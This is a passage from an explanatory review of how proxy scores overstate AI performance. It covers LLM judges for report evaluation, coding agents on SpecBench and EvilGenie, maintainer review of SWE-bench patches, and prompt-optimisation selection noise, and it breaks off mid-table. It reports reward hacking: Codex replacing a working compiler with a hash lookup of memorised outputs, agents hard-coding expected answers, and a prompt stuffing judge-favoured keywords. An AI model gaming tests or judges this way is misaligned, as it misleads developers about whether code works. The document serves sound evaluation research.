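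Across all submissions, the automatic and human rankings correlated at τ = 0.663 on sentence support and 0.549 on nugget coverage. Coverage was also much lower when people checked it. The baseline fell from 0.498 to 0.227, and no submission exceeded 0.232. A nugget counted only if the sentence containing it had adequate citations, so strict citation grading lowered the coverage score too.

### Rankings when every system uses the judge

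*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) studied circularity in document search, where systems rank passages instead of writing reports. The judge, UMBRELA, uses a language model to grade how relevant each passage is to a query. Its ranking of 75 TREC 2024 systems agreed with the human ranking at τ = 0.89. Without the 15 weakest systems, which were easy to tell apart from the rest, τ was 0.84.

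Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results. Among the top 60 systems, τ fell to 0.63, and the share of pairs on which UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five, τ was −0.40, so the two rankings put 7 of the 10 pairs in opposite orders. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human grades.

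Some of the fall in agreement may have occurred because systems that share a final reordering step produce more similar results, so small errors in either set of grades can change their order. People had judged only 27 queries, and agreement on the top 20 systems was already weak before the simulation, with τ at 0.51, and fell to 0.44 afterwards. The inflated scores are stronger evidence of circularity, because a system that sorts passages by UMBRELA's grades will naturally do well when UMBRELA grades the result.

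The same simulation supports using judges inside systems. Reordering by UMBRELA's grades consistently improved the systems' scores under human grades. In the actual competition, a team applied a similar model-based step to the organisers' baseline and moved it from 9th to 4th in the human ranking. Dietz and colleagues likewise recommend adopting any judge component that people judge to improve reports, and they single out citation filtering.

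### Blind evaluation

In a *blind evaluation*, developers submit a system without seeing the nuggets, prompts or other details that will determine its score. Dietz and colleagues recommend sharing test collections through platforms that support this. They point to TREC's Auto-Judge track, which uses the TIRA platform. The track includes their altered versions of CRUCIBLE so that organisers can see whether an automatic judge overrates those versions.

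Blinding would have prevented the most extreme result in *Insider Knowledge*, because CRUCIBLE could not have copied a list it never received. It offers less protection against a system that resembles the judge. Clarke and Dietz describe a TREC 2024 submission designed to exploit automatic grading. It pooled passages from 15 preliminary rankings, then had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs. The prompts came from earlier research, not from UMBRELA, yet the submission still ranked 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessors. Keeping a prompt secret may therefore achieve little if other prompts lead to similar judgements.

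Dietz and colleagues suggest further safeguards, including using several prompts together and judge models that developers do not have. Each makes the judge harder to imitate, but if the list of nuggets is secret, outside researchers cannot check it for missing or badly worded ones.

### Nuggets written by people

In TREC 2024, assessors took about 2.5 hours per question to write a list of nuggets from scratch and about an hour to edit a model's draft. Pradeep and colleagues take the hour of editing as a sign that assessors thought carefully about the draft and didn't just approve it. They also suggest that the draft may have influenced the edited lists, which could help explain why fully automatic scoring agreed better with those lists than with the ones people wrote alone. If so, the agreement was higher partly because the model influenced both the automatic scores and the edited lists.

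*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes that people decide what matters before they see any suggestion from a model. The assessor reads anonymous reports in random order, highlights important passages or makes notes, and classes each point as something a report must have, should have or should avoid. A model then turns the notes into a consistently worded question, which the assessor can edit. The model also finds matching passages in the reports, so the assessor can see whether the wording is too narrow or too broad. Once the list of questions is finished, a model checks every report against it.

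This procedure keeps a model from choosing the criteria, but the assessor still starts from reports that models wrote and could easily overlook a fact missing from all of them. Dietz presents a working prototype but has not yet compared its lists with those from other methods.

Nuggets written by people can also be predictable, as CRUCIBLE's question about Dewayne Johnson shows. Predicting them can be a useful skill, because a good report writer has to work out what the reader needs to know. Lawrie and colleagues planned a RAGTIME task for 2026 to test this directly, in which systems predict the questions a report should answer and assessors match the predictions to nuggets. A high score would be good evidence that a system understood the request if people had written the nuggets independently. If a similar model had drafted them, the score might show only that the two models made the same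 choices.

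## Programs that pass visible tests and fail held-out ones

A software test runs a program on a fixed input, compares the output with the expected one, and returns a pass or a fail. This leaves less room for disagreement than asking assessors whether a report contains a fact. Developers therefore often give a suite of tests to a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises code with little supervision) and use the share of tests passed as the proxy score. But a suite covers only the cases that somebody thought to include, and an agent can write far more code than anyone will read.

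*SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI, measures how much such a score can overstate how well a program works. Each of its 30 tasks asks an agent to build a whole program. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and a suite of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A held-out suite, which the agent never sees, tests the same features in combination. The benchmark reports the *reward hacking gap*, which is the proxy gap between the shares of visible and held-out tests passed.

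Zhao and colleagues argue that the held-out tests add no requirements, because the specification includes a warning that users will combine the features. For every task, the reference solution passes both suites. This proves that a single program can pass all the tests, but not that the specification requires everything they check.

### Why features that work alone can fail together

A database stores data in tables and answers queries about them. In the query language SQL, JOIN matches rows from two tables, GROUP BY collects rows that share a value, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. In an invented example, one table lists employees with their department number and salary: Ana (1, 60), Ben (1, 40) and Cleo (2, 30). A second table names department 1 as Sales and department 2 as Support.

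| Query | Correct answer | Answer from separately written features |
|---|---|---|
| JOIN: each employee with the name of the department | Ana Sales, Ben Sales, Cleo Support | Correct |
| GROUP BY: average salary for each department number | 1: 50, 2: 30 | Correct |
| HAVING: department numbers with an average above 40 | 1 | Correct |
| All three: department names with an average above 40 | Sales | Error: unknown column |

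The GROUP BY code looks for its column in the employees table because that is where the column is in the second and third queries. In the last query, the department's name is in the other table, and only the joined result contains both department names and salaries. The JOIN code can display that result but does not store it in a form that the GROUP BY code can read. The first three tests give an agent no reason to build a sound design, in which every step would take in a table with its list of columns and output another, so that later steps would not need to know where a column came from.

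Agents in SpecBench often wrote their databases this way. One database passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the held-out ones. The task has only 15 visible and 11 held-out tests, so each held-out test is worth about 9 percentage points, and 35% corresponds to about four passes.

### Gaps across agents and tasks

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, while held-out scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

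The largest gaps occurred on the largest programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (28 in the paper's abstract). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so length poorly predicts the gap on any particular task.

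Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of interactions between features grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, while 50 form 1,225. The visible suites may also contribute to the trend, because they hardly grow with the programs. Short tasks have 53 visible tests on average and long tasks have 54, although the long reference solutions contain nine times as much code. That is about ten tests per thousand lines on short tasks and about one on long tasks. The trend might be weaker if longer programs had more visible tests.

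Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and found that held-out scores rose with MMLU while visible scores barely changed. A developer who compared a cheap model with an expensive one on the visible tests alone would have seen almost no difference. Newer models are now available, and this trend suggests that they would do better, but not how much better.

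### Longer searches

A separate program controlled each agent and repeatedly asked it to extend or repair an earlier version of the code. Under the *Linear* method, the agent repeatedly revised one version, and the program returned the last revision. *Autoresearch* worked the same way but kept the version with the highest visible score. *AIDE* built a tree of versions and usually continued from the one with the highest visible score. No method was best for every agent. AIDE gave Codex its highest held-out score but gave OpenCode its largest gap.

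The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search for all three agents, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. The 90th percentile often grew too. With more steps, an agent can improve the program's design, but it can also add a special fix for each failing test.

An earlier study by the same group, included in their appendix, found a steeper rise. Agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor. The proxy was the speed of the operation on its own, and the held-out criterion was the speed of training a whole model that used it. Between step 10 and step 100, the gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 to 57.8 points.

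The researchers counted any kernel that improved on the first measure but not the second as reward hacking. This definition is too broad. If an operation takes 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, and random variation in the timing could hide that. Some of these kernels may therefore have been real improvements to operations that took little of the training time.

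The same study tested whether models could curb their own reward hacking by reviewing the history of the search for signs of it. When each improvement in the proxy triggered a review, the rate of reward hacking on the kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second benchmark, of ten algorithm problems, the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with the same reviews.

### A lookup table in place of a compiler

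A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a machine can run. A genuine one splits the text into symbols, works out their structure and generates matching instructions, so it can handle programs that its author has never seen. Codex found another way to pass the visible tests for a C compiler:

1. It compiled and ran the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and recorded what each one printed.
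2. It computed a hash of each program's source code, a short code that changes if the text changes.
3. It stored the hashes and the recorded outputs in a table of 2,900 lines.
4. Its "compiler" computed the hash of any program it received, looked up the output, and produced instructions that printed it.

This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler.

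| Version | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The model wrote the lookup table exploit, and AIDE's selection rule chose it over the working program because it scored higher on the visible tests. Its visible score was 44 points higher than the working program's and its held-out score was 43 points lower, a transfer ratio of about −0.98. An engineer who tried the final version on one new program would have found the problem.

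### Adding combined tests to the visible suite

Letting the agent see tests that combine features did not consistently narrow the gap between visible and held-out results. Zhao and colleagues compared three visible suites: the original, one with added combination tests, and one with combination tests about as difficult as the held-out ones. The held-out suite stayed the same. When the agent saw combination tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely moved on several others.

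The researchers conclude that wider tests help an agent that could build the combined features but had no feedback prompting it to. If the combinations are too hard for the agent, its attempts to pass the extra tests may damage code that other features depend on.

However, the new tests also change the visible score, so the change in the gap does not measure the benefit. Suppose a database passes every single-feature test and 65% of combination tests, so its gap is 35 points. If the developer adds three combination tests to the visible suite for each single-feature test, the unchanged program passes (1 + 3 × 0.65)/4 = 74% of that suite, and the gap falls to 9 points. The agent probably improved the real database, since agents usually raise their visible scores to nearly 100%, but only a rise in the held-out score would prove it.

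This arithmetic cannot explain the compiler result, because adding tests that a program partly fails lowers its visible score and narrows the gap. The gap widened, so either the held-out score fell or the agent passed more visible tests in a way that did not carry over to the held-out ones. The widening could also be due to chance. Gaps in AIDE runs on the original compiler task ranged from 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55, so a difference of 25 points would mean little unless it came from many runs.

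Combination tests can therefore improve the target, but the developer then needs other combinations to check the result, as with the coverage gate for business plans.

### Whether the gap measures reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs suggests that a positive gap does not always mean the agent has gamed the visible tests, although they interpret it that way. They sorted the programs into genuine solutions, programs whose features did not work together, programs that failed on unusual cases, and deliberate exploits. Exploits were rare, while failures to combine features were far more common, especially among weaker models. The researchers also say that the agent that wrote the 35% database was not deliberately hacking.

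A gap between visible and held-out scores can appear without any attempt to exploit the tests. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 90% of the time, each visible test covers one feature, and each held-out test combines three. If the errors are independent, the program passes 90% of the visible tests and 0.9³, or 73%, of the held-out ones, a gap of 17 points that arises because the combined tests are harder. The agent may have lacked the ability to write a better program, which would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps.

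A gap of zero can also mislead, because some of the compilers with no gap did not work at all and failed both suites. As with checklist scores, changes during the optimisation are better evidence than the size of the gap. For example, the switch to the lookup table raised the visible score and reduced the held-out score to zero.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written outside SpecBench, under human supervision. Its developers had used the GCC torture suite, a collection of over 900 C programs, as their target, and the compiler passed all of it. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures came from 61 tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. For example, it accepted a call that passed three values to a function that takes two. The torture suite contains only valid programs,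 so passing it did not require the compiler to reject invalid ones.

This is a clear case of missing criteria, but it also raises questions about the held-out suite. A test for rejecting an invalid program checks a different requirement, rather than a combination of features from the visible tests. A compiler's author might infer that requirement from the C language but could not learn it from the visible suite. Another 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the torture suite, so about half of the held-out suite was not held out for this compiler. If the compiler passed those 150 again, it passed only about 66% of the remaining 149.

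### Judges that read the code

A reader can recognise a table of memorised answers in a program's code without running any tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared reading with testing and found that model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, with the visible tests in a file the agents could read and edit. They held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. People reviewed the submissions an automatic method had flagged.

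Across three commercial agents, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, such as programs with the expected answers written into them. Three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three shortcut solutions by Claude Code also passed the held-out tests, because the problem's tests covered too few situations. On problems with sound tests, the judges GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program.

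The evidence for the judges' accuracy is weaker than it appears. The reported rates for Codex and Claude Code correspond to only about four reward hacks on the problems with sound tests. The reviewers assumed that most unflagged submissions were honest, so any hack that every method missed would not count as an error. Gabor and colleagues also expect detection to be harder in larger programs, and cite another study in which judges did much worse on such tasks.

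Their finding need not conflict with SpecBench, because the held-out tests differ. A random sample of the same tests misses the same faults as the visible ones, whereas SpecBench's combined tests check for a known weakness. The judges also assess whether a program cheats rather than how well it works. A judge would probably flag the lookup table as cheating but might describe the 35% database as an honest attempt. That description would be correct, but the developer would still have a database that fails most realistic queries.

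A 2026 revision of *EvilGenie* added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Reward hacking showed no significant trend by release date overall, though it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues warn that newer models solve more of these problems without hacking, so they may now hack on harder tasks instead.

Newer judges still struggle with code that is wrong but not dishonest. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches (proposed code changes) for Django, a framework for building websites. Agents had written the patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and every patch had passed the benchmark's tests. According to the stricter SWE-ABS tests and a later recheck, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The reviewers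 could read the surrounding code and run tests of their own.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

"Effort" is a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. More effort helped, but even at the best setting, reviewers accepted almost half of the wrong patches. They rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews. Shen's company makes a tool that reviews code in this way, so reporting high error rates goes against its commercial interest.

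### Patches that maintainers would not accept

Tests and judges both stand in for maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide whether to merge a patch into it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, compared test results with that decision. Its *Research Update* (2025) reports an early version of this comparison, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these. All four needed more tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation, but only one had a fault in its main functionality.

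METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) later reported a larger comparison (a PR, or pull request, is a request to merge a patch). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, apparently 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of those.

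METR divided the models' merge rates by this figure. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After the adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests might catch these faults. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A test that only runs the code cannot measure those qualities, so for these patches the difference reflects criteria that the tests leave out.

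METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Human developers normally revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it, but the models had only one attempt. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, by about 10 points a year, but the difference was not significant among models that led the field when they were released.

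### Strict tests that reject correct programs

A held-out test can be wrong. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously flawed.

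In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One problem involves making a diagram tool read type annotations. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a patch that fixed three faults.

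A model can pass a test that requires details missing from the problem description if it has seen the original solution in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible from their descriptions. In one case, the model's reasoning included the possibility that a parameter required by the tests had appeared in a later version of Django. Such tests can therefore reward memory of the answer over the ability to solve the problem.

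METR's maintainers found fewer unfair rejections than OpenAI did. Among patches that had failed the automated tests, they found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 problems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had selected problems that a model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely, and METR's sample is small enough to allow a true rate of nearly 20%. A maintainer might also reject a working patch because of its style.

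OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of an 80% pass rate must come from broken tasks.

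Faulty tests can also cause reward hacking. Nine of the contest problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's rules. Codex wrote expected answers into its programs for four of those nine, compared with one of the other 145. Some of the nine were almost impossible to pass any other way.

The stricter tests that Shen and colleagues used have the same weakness. SWE-ABS derives its tests from the official solution, partly with a language model, so they may require details that are not in the original problem. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the 55 wrong patches and concluded that, for 32 of them, the problem may not require what the failing test checks. Some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct decisions. However, Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers, so its judgement of these patches is questionable.

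Having agents write the tests does not yet avoid this problem. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) measured whether four coding agents could turn a written specification into checks that were both faithful and thorough. None succeeded on more than 63% of the tasks, mainly because their checks imposed requirements that were not in the specification and copied details of the reference program.

Shen and colleagues audited a strict criterion more carefully. They rechecked all 90 labels against written rules, including those the reviewers had agreed with, because rechecking only the disagreements could have made the reviewers look better but never worse. Eleven labels changed. Eight patches that had failed the strict tests were correct, and three that had passed were wrong.

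## Prompts chosen by their score on a small test set

Even if every item in a small test set is sound, a mediocre candidate can score well by luck, and a search that keeps the highest scorer will often keep a lucky one. This is a common problem in prompt search, also called prompt optimisation. In each round of a typical search, a language model reads the current prompt and some of its failures, then proposes several new prompts. The optimiser scores them on a fixed set of items, called the *selection set* or validation set, and keeps the best one if it beats the current prompt.

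Some optimisers keep more than one prompt at a time. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning Models* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, GEPA, which maintains a pool that includes prompts with the best scores on particular items. GEPA tries each new prompt on a small batch of training items and runs it on the full validation set only if the score on that batch improves. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest validation score.

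### How luck inflates the winning score

Suppose that a search produces 20 prompts, each of which would answer exactly half of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 16 items, the score of any one prompt has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125, or 12.5 points. The highest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 23 points better than it is. On 256 items the standard deviation is 3.1 points, and the winner will look about 6 points better than it is. In general, for K equally good prompts with accuracy p and a test of n items,

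expected inflation ≈ κ × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where κ is the expected highest of K standard normal draws (1.03 for 4 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.43 for 80). Testing four times as many prompts, 80 instead of 20, raises the inflation by only 30%. Halving it takes four times as many items.

Versions of one prompt usually get many of the same items right. This reduces the inflation, because only the items on which the versions differ can separate their scores. If half of the error variance is common to all 20 prompts, the inflation on 16 items falls from 23 points to about 16.5.

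A small set can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right, but their scores on 120 held-out items differed by more than 8 points. *SPLICE* (2026), which introduces another prompt optimiser, reports a validation gain that was almost entirely selection noise. The search raised the validation score from 54.0 to 59.9 but the test score only from 56.2 to 56.3, a transfer ratio of 0.02.

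### A planned test of the winner's curse

Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in Qwen models that rewrote their own prompts. In each of 20 generations, the model received its current prompt and four failures and wrote four new versions. The program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current prompt on the selection set, which stayed the same throughout the run. The held-out score came from a separate set of 600 items.

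The models had three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). TREC here is a dataset, not the evaluation campaign that scored cited reports. Fixed rules scored the answers, so there was no judge to exploit.

After an exploratory study, Hu and Tang wrote down the design and hypotheses of the main study before its first run. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 had finished. The failures came from a separate pool of items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

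| Model size and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final proxy gap, 16 items | Final proxy gap, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The larger set reduced the proxy gap in every row, though the reduction on Banking77 was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). It also led to better prompts on TREC, but not reliably on the other tasks. With 16 items on Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

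The planned study also tested stricter rules for accepting a change. One rule chose a prompt on half of the selection set and required it to beat the current prompt on the other half. Another used a threshold based on the results of a pilot run. With 16 items, these rules ended on average 1.6 and 2.1 points below the keep-if-better rule, and neither difference was significant. A conventional significance test accepted so few changes that it lost 7 points of the gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12 with the larger one.

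In an exploratory analysis of single decisions on fresh items, the stricter rules helped, mainly by accepting fewer changes. They may have added little over whole runs because a current prompt with a lucky score is already hard to replace. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, but their experiments do not isolate it.

The exploratory runs also suggest why caution seemed attractive. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the current one. When most proposals are harmful, the ones that pass are especially likely to have passed by luck. Suppose a new prompt is truly 10 points worse than the current one, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 10 points. The new prompt will pass about 16% of the time, and when it does, it will appear about 5 points better on average.

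### Validation scores in GEPA and MIPROv2

In follow-up experiments, Hu and Tang applied GEPA to a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. They planned these runs in a research log but cut the budget and added the reported-gain measure after seeing some results, so this evidence is less secure than that from the pre-registered study. The table compares gains after 1,000 evaluations, each of which runs one prompt on one item.

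| Task | Validation gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Validation gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

GEPA's held-out gain was about 19 points on TREC, 1 to 2 points on Banking77 and nothing on GSM8K, where the model already scored 95%. The size of the validation set barely affected these gains, but scores on a 16-item validation set made them look much larger.

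The larger set probably failed to produce better prompts because it used up the evaluation budget. After 1,000 evaluations, GEPA had found 3 candidates with 256 validation items. After 2,250, it had found 9 with 256 items and 91 with 16, and the held-out gains still did not favour the larger set. A small validation set therefore allowed a wider search, but nobody should report the score on that set as the gain.

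MIPROv2, another optimiser, writes its list of prompts before searching for the best one, so a larger validation set does not shorten the list. Its held-out gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 validation items and 5.8 points with 16. On Banking77, the prompts it chose with 16 items scored 5.0 points higher than the original on the validation set but 1.6 points lower on the held-out items.

The overstatement persisted when GEPA started from a prompt it had already optimised. With 16 items, the validation score implied a further gain of 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77. The held-out gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

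### Checking a gain against luck

Many validation gains partly carry over to the test set. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examines 17 edited prompts and finds an average gain of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test, a transfer ratio of about 0.66. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, nine also improved on test.

Giummarra and colleagues estimated how large a gain luck alone could produce. They took the item-by-item differences between the chosen prompt and the original and shifted them to average zero. They then flipped the signs at random, once for each candidate the optimiser had tried, and kept the highest average. They repeated this 20,000 times.

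For DeepSeek V4 Flash on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the reported validation gain was 6.0 points for each of two optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt. GEPA had tried three candidates on 100 items, and in a simulation, luck alone produced a gain of more than 4.9 points only 5% of the time. SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice attached to the prompt, had made 20 comparisons on 50 items, where the median simulated gain from luck was 6.2 points. On held-out problems, GEPA gained 4.4 points and SkillOpt gained 0.4. The optimisers used different scoring formulas, so their validation gains are not strictly equivalent, but the simulation results correctly indicated which was more likely to be real.

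With Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, SkillOpt raised its selection score by 15.6 points, but the held-out score fell by 3.2. Giummarra and colleagues had not saved the data needed to simulate the effect of luck in this run. In the corresponding run with DeepSeek, luck would have accounted for more than 9.1 points only 5% of the time. If the noise was similar in the Qwen run, something besides luck probably contributed to its result.

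### When the optimiser exploits the judge

More test items reduce selection noise, but they do not correct a judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes such a judge in the production system whose pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision. The system reviewed contracts for compliance, and the judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimised prompt instructed the system to begin every explanation with a fixed passage containing keywords the judge favoured.

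Each suite that scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases, but a rise of 57 points is much more than luck would normally produce on a set that small. Detecting the problem required a different measure, the system's precision.

Even Wahi's best evidence of a real gain leaves some doubt. One optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on a suite's 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on its 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, and a model judged both sets, so the similar gains do not rule out exploitation.

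An obvious remedy is to improve the judge. Wahi reports six rounds of testing a judge that rated the quality of 54 codebases from 1 to 5, the first with the original instructions and the others with changes to them. The percentages in the paper correspond to the following numbers of exact matches with the reference ratings:

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches out of 54 |
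|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 |
| 3 | Limits on scores for memory leaks in server code | 25 |
| 4 | Reasoning steps to verify the score | 24 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for a similar fault in interface code | 23 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 28 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the criteria achieved nothing and that only changing the order of the output reliably improved results. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. The last version matched the reference ratings on only three more codebases than the original did, and it was the best of several versions tested on one small set, so selection noise could account for the difference. Its average error also fell from 0.67 to 0.57 of a rating point, which modestly supports the change. A model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54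 codebases.

The judge's development also shows the effect of a small tuning set. The developers tuned its prompt to 80% exact agreement with human ratings on 15 codebases, but the same prompt reached 51.9% on all 54.

### A lead that held under other judges

Some prompts tuned with one judge also do well with other judges. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) introduce the Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*. PDO has a judge compare two prompts' answers to the same question. It uses most of its comparisons on pairs of promising prompts where it is still unclear which is better, and creates new prompts by modifying the one currently ranked highest.

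Llama 3.3 both guided the search and scored the final answers, so the prompts might have been fitted to that model's scoring. To check this, Wu and colleagues took ten random prompts from PDO and ten from a rival method, SPO. Judge models from three other developers then scored the same answers to web search questions from 1 to 5, using reference answers for comparison.

| Judge | PDO | SPO | Lead |
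|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

PDO led SPO under every judge, by an average of 0.15 under the four new ones, about five-sixths of the original lead. This evidence covers only one category of question and doesn't measure PDO's gain over an unoptimised prompt. SPO also optimises prompts with a judge's comparisons, so if both methods had fitted their prompts to Llama 3.3's preferences equally, the effect would cancel out of the lead. In a blind comparison of 20 pairs of answers, ten human raters agreed with Llama 3.3's preference 87% of the time on average.

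Tasks with known answers provide a stricter check. PDO achieved the highest accuracy of the methods that used no answer labels on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On one of the other three, a task about geometric shapes, it reached 59.8% and SPO 65.0%. When two prompts gave different answers on this task, Llama 3.3, the judge, picked the correct one 59% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked it 87% of the time, and PDO overtook SPO with Claude as the judge.

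### Lenient and strict judges of legal answers

The judge used for tuning can also affect how well a prompt does with other judges. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for Swiss law exam questions using a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. The optimiser drew feedback from 60 questions, chose prompts on another 240, and stopped after six rounds. The results below are gains over the benchmark's original prompt, in points out of 100. They come from a final test on 2,541 different questions, so selection noise could not inflate them.

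| Model answering | Tuned on lenient, scored by strict | Tuned on strict, scored by strict | Tuned on lenient, scored by lenient | Tuned on strict, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
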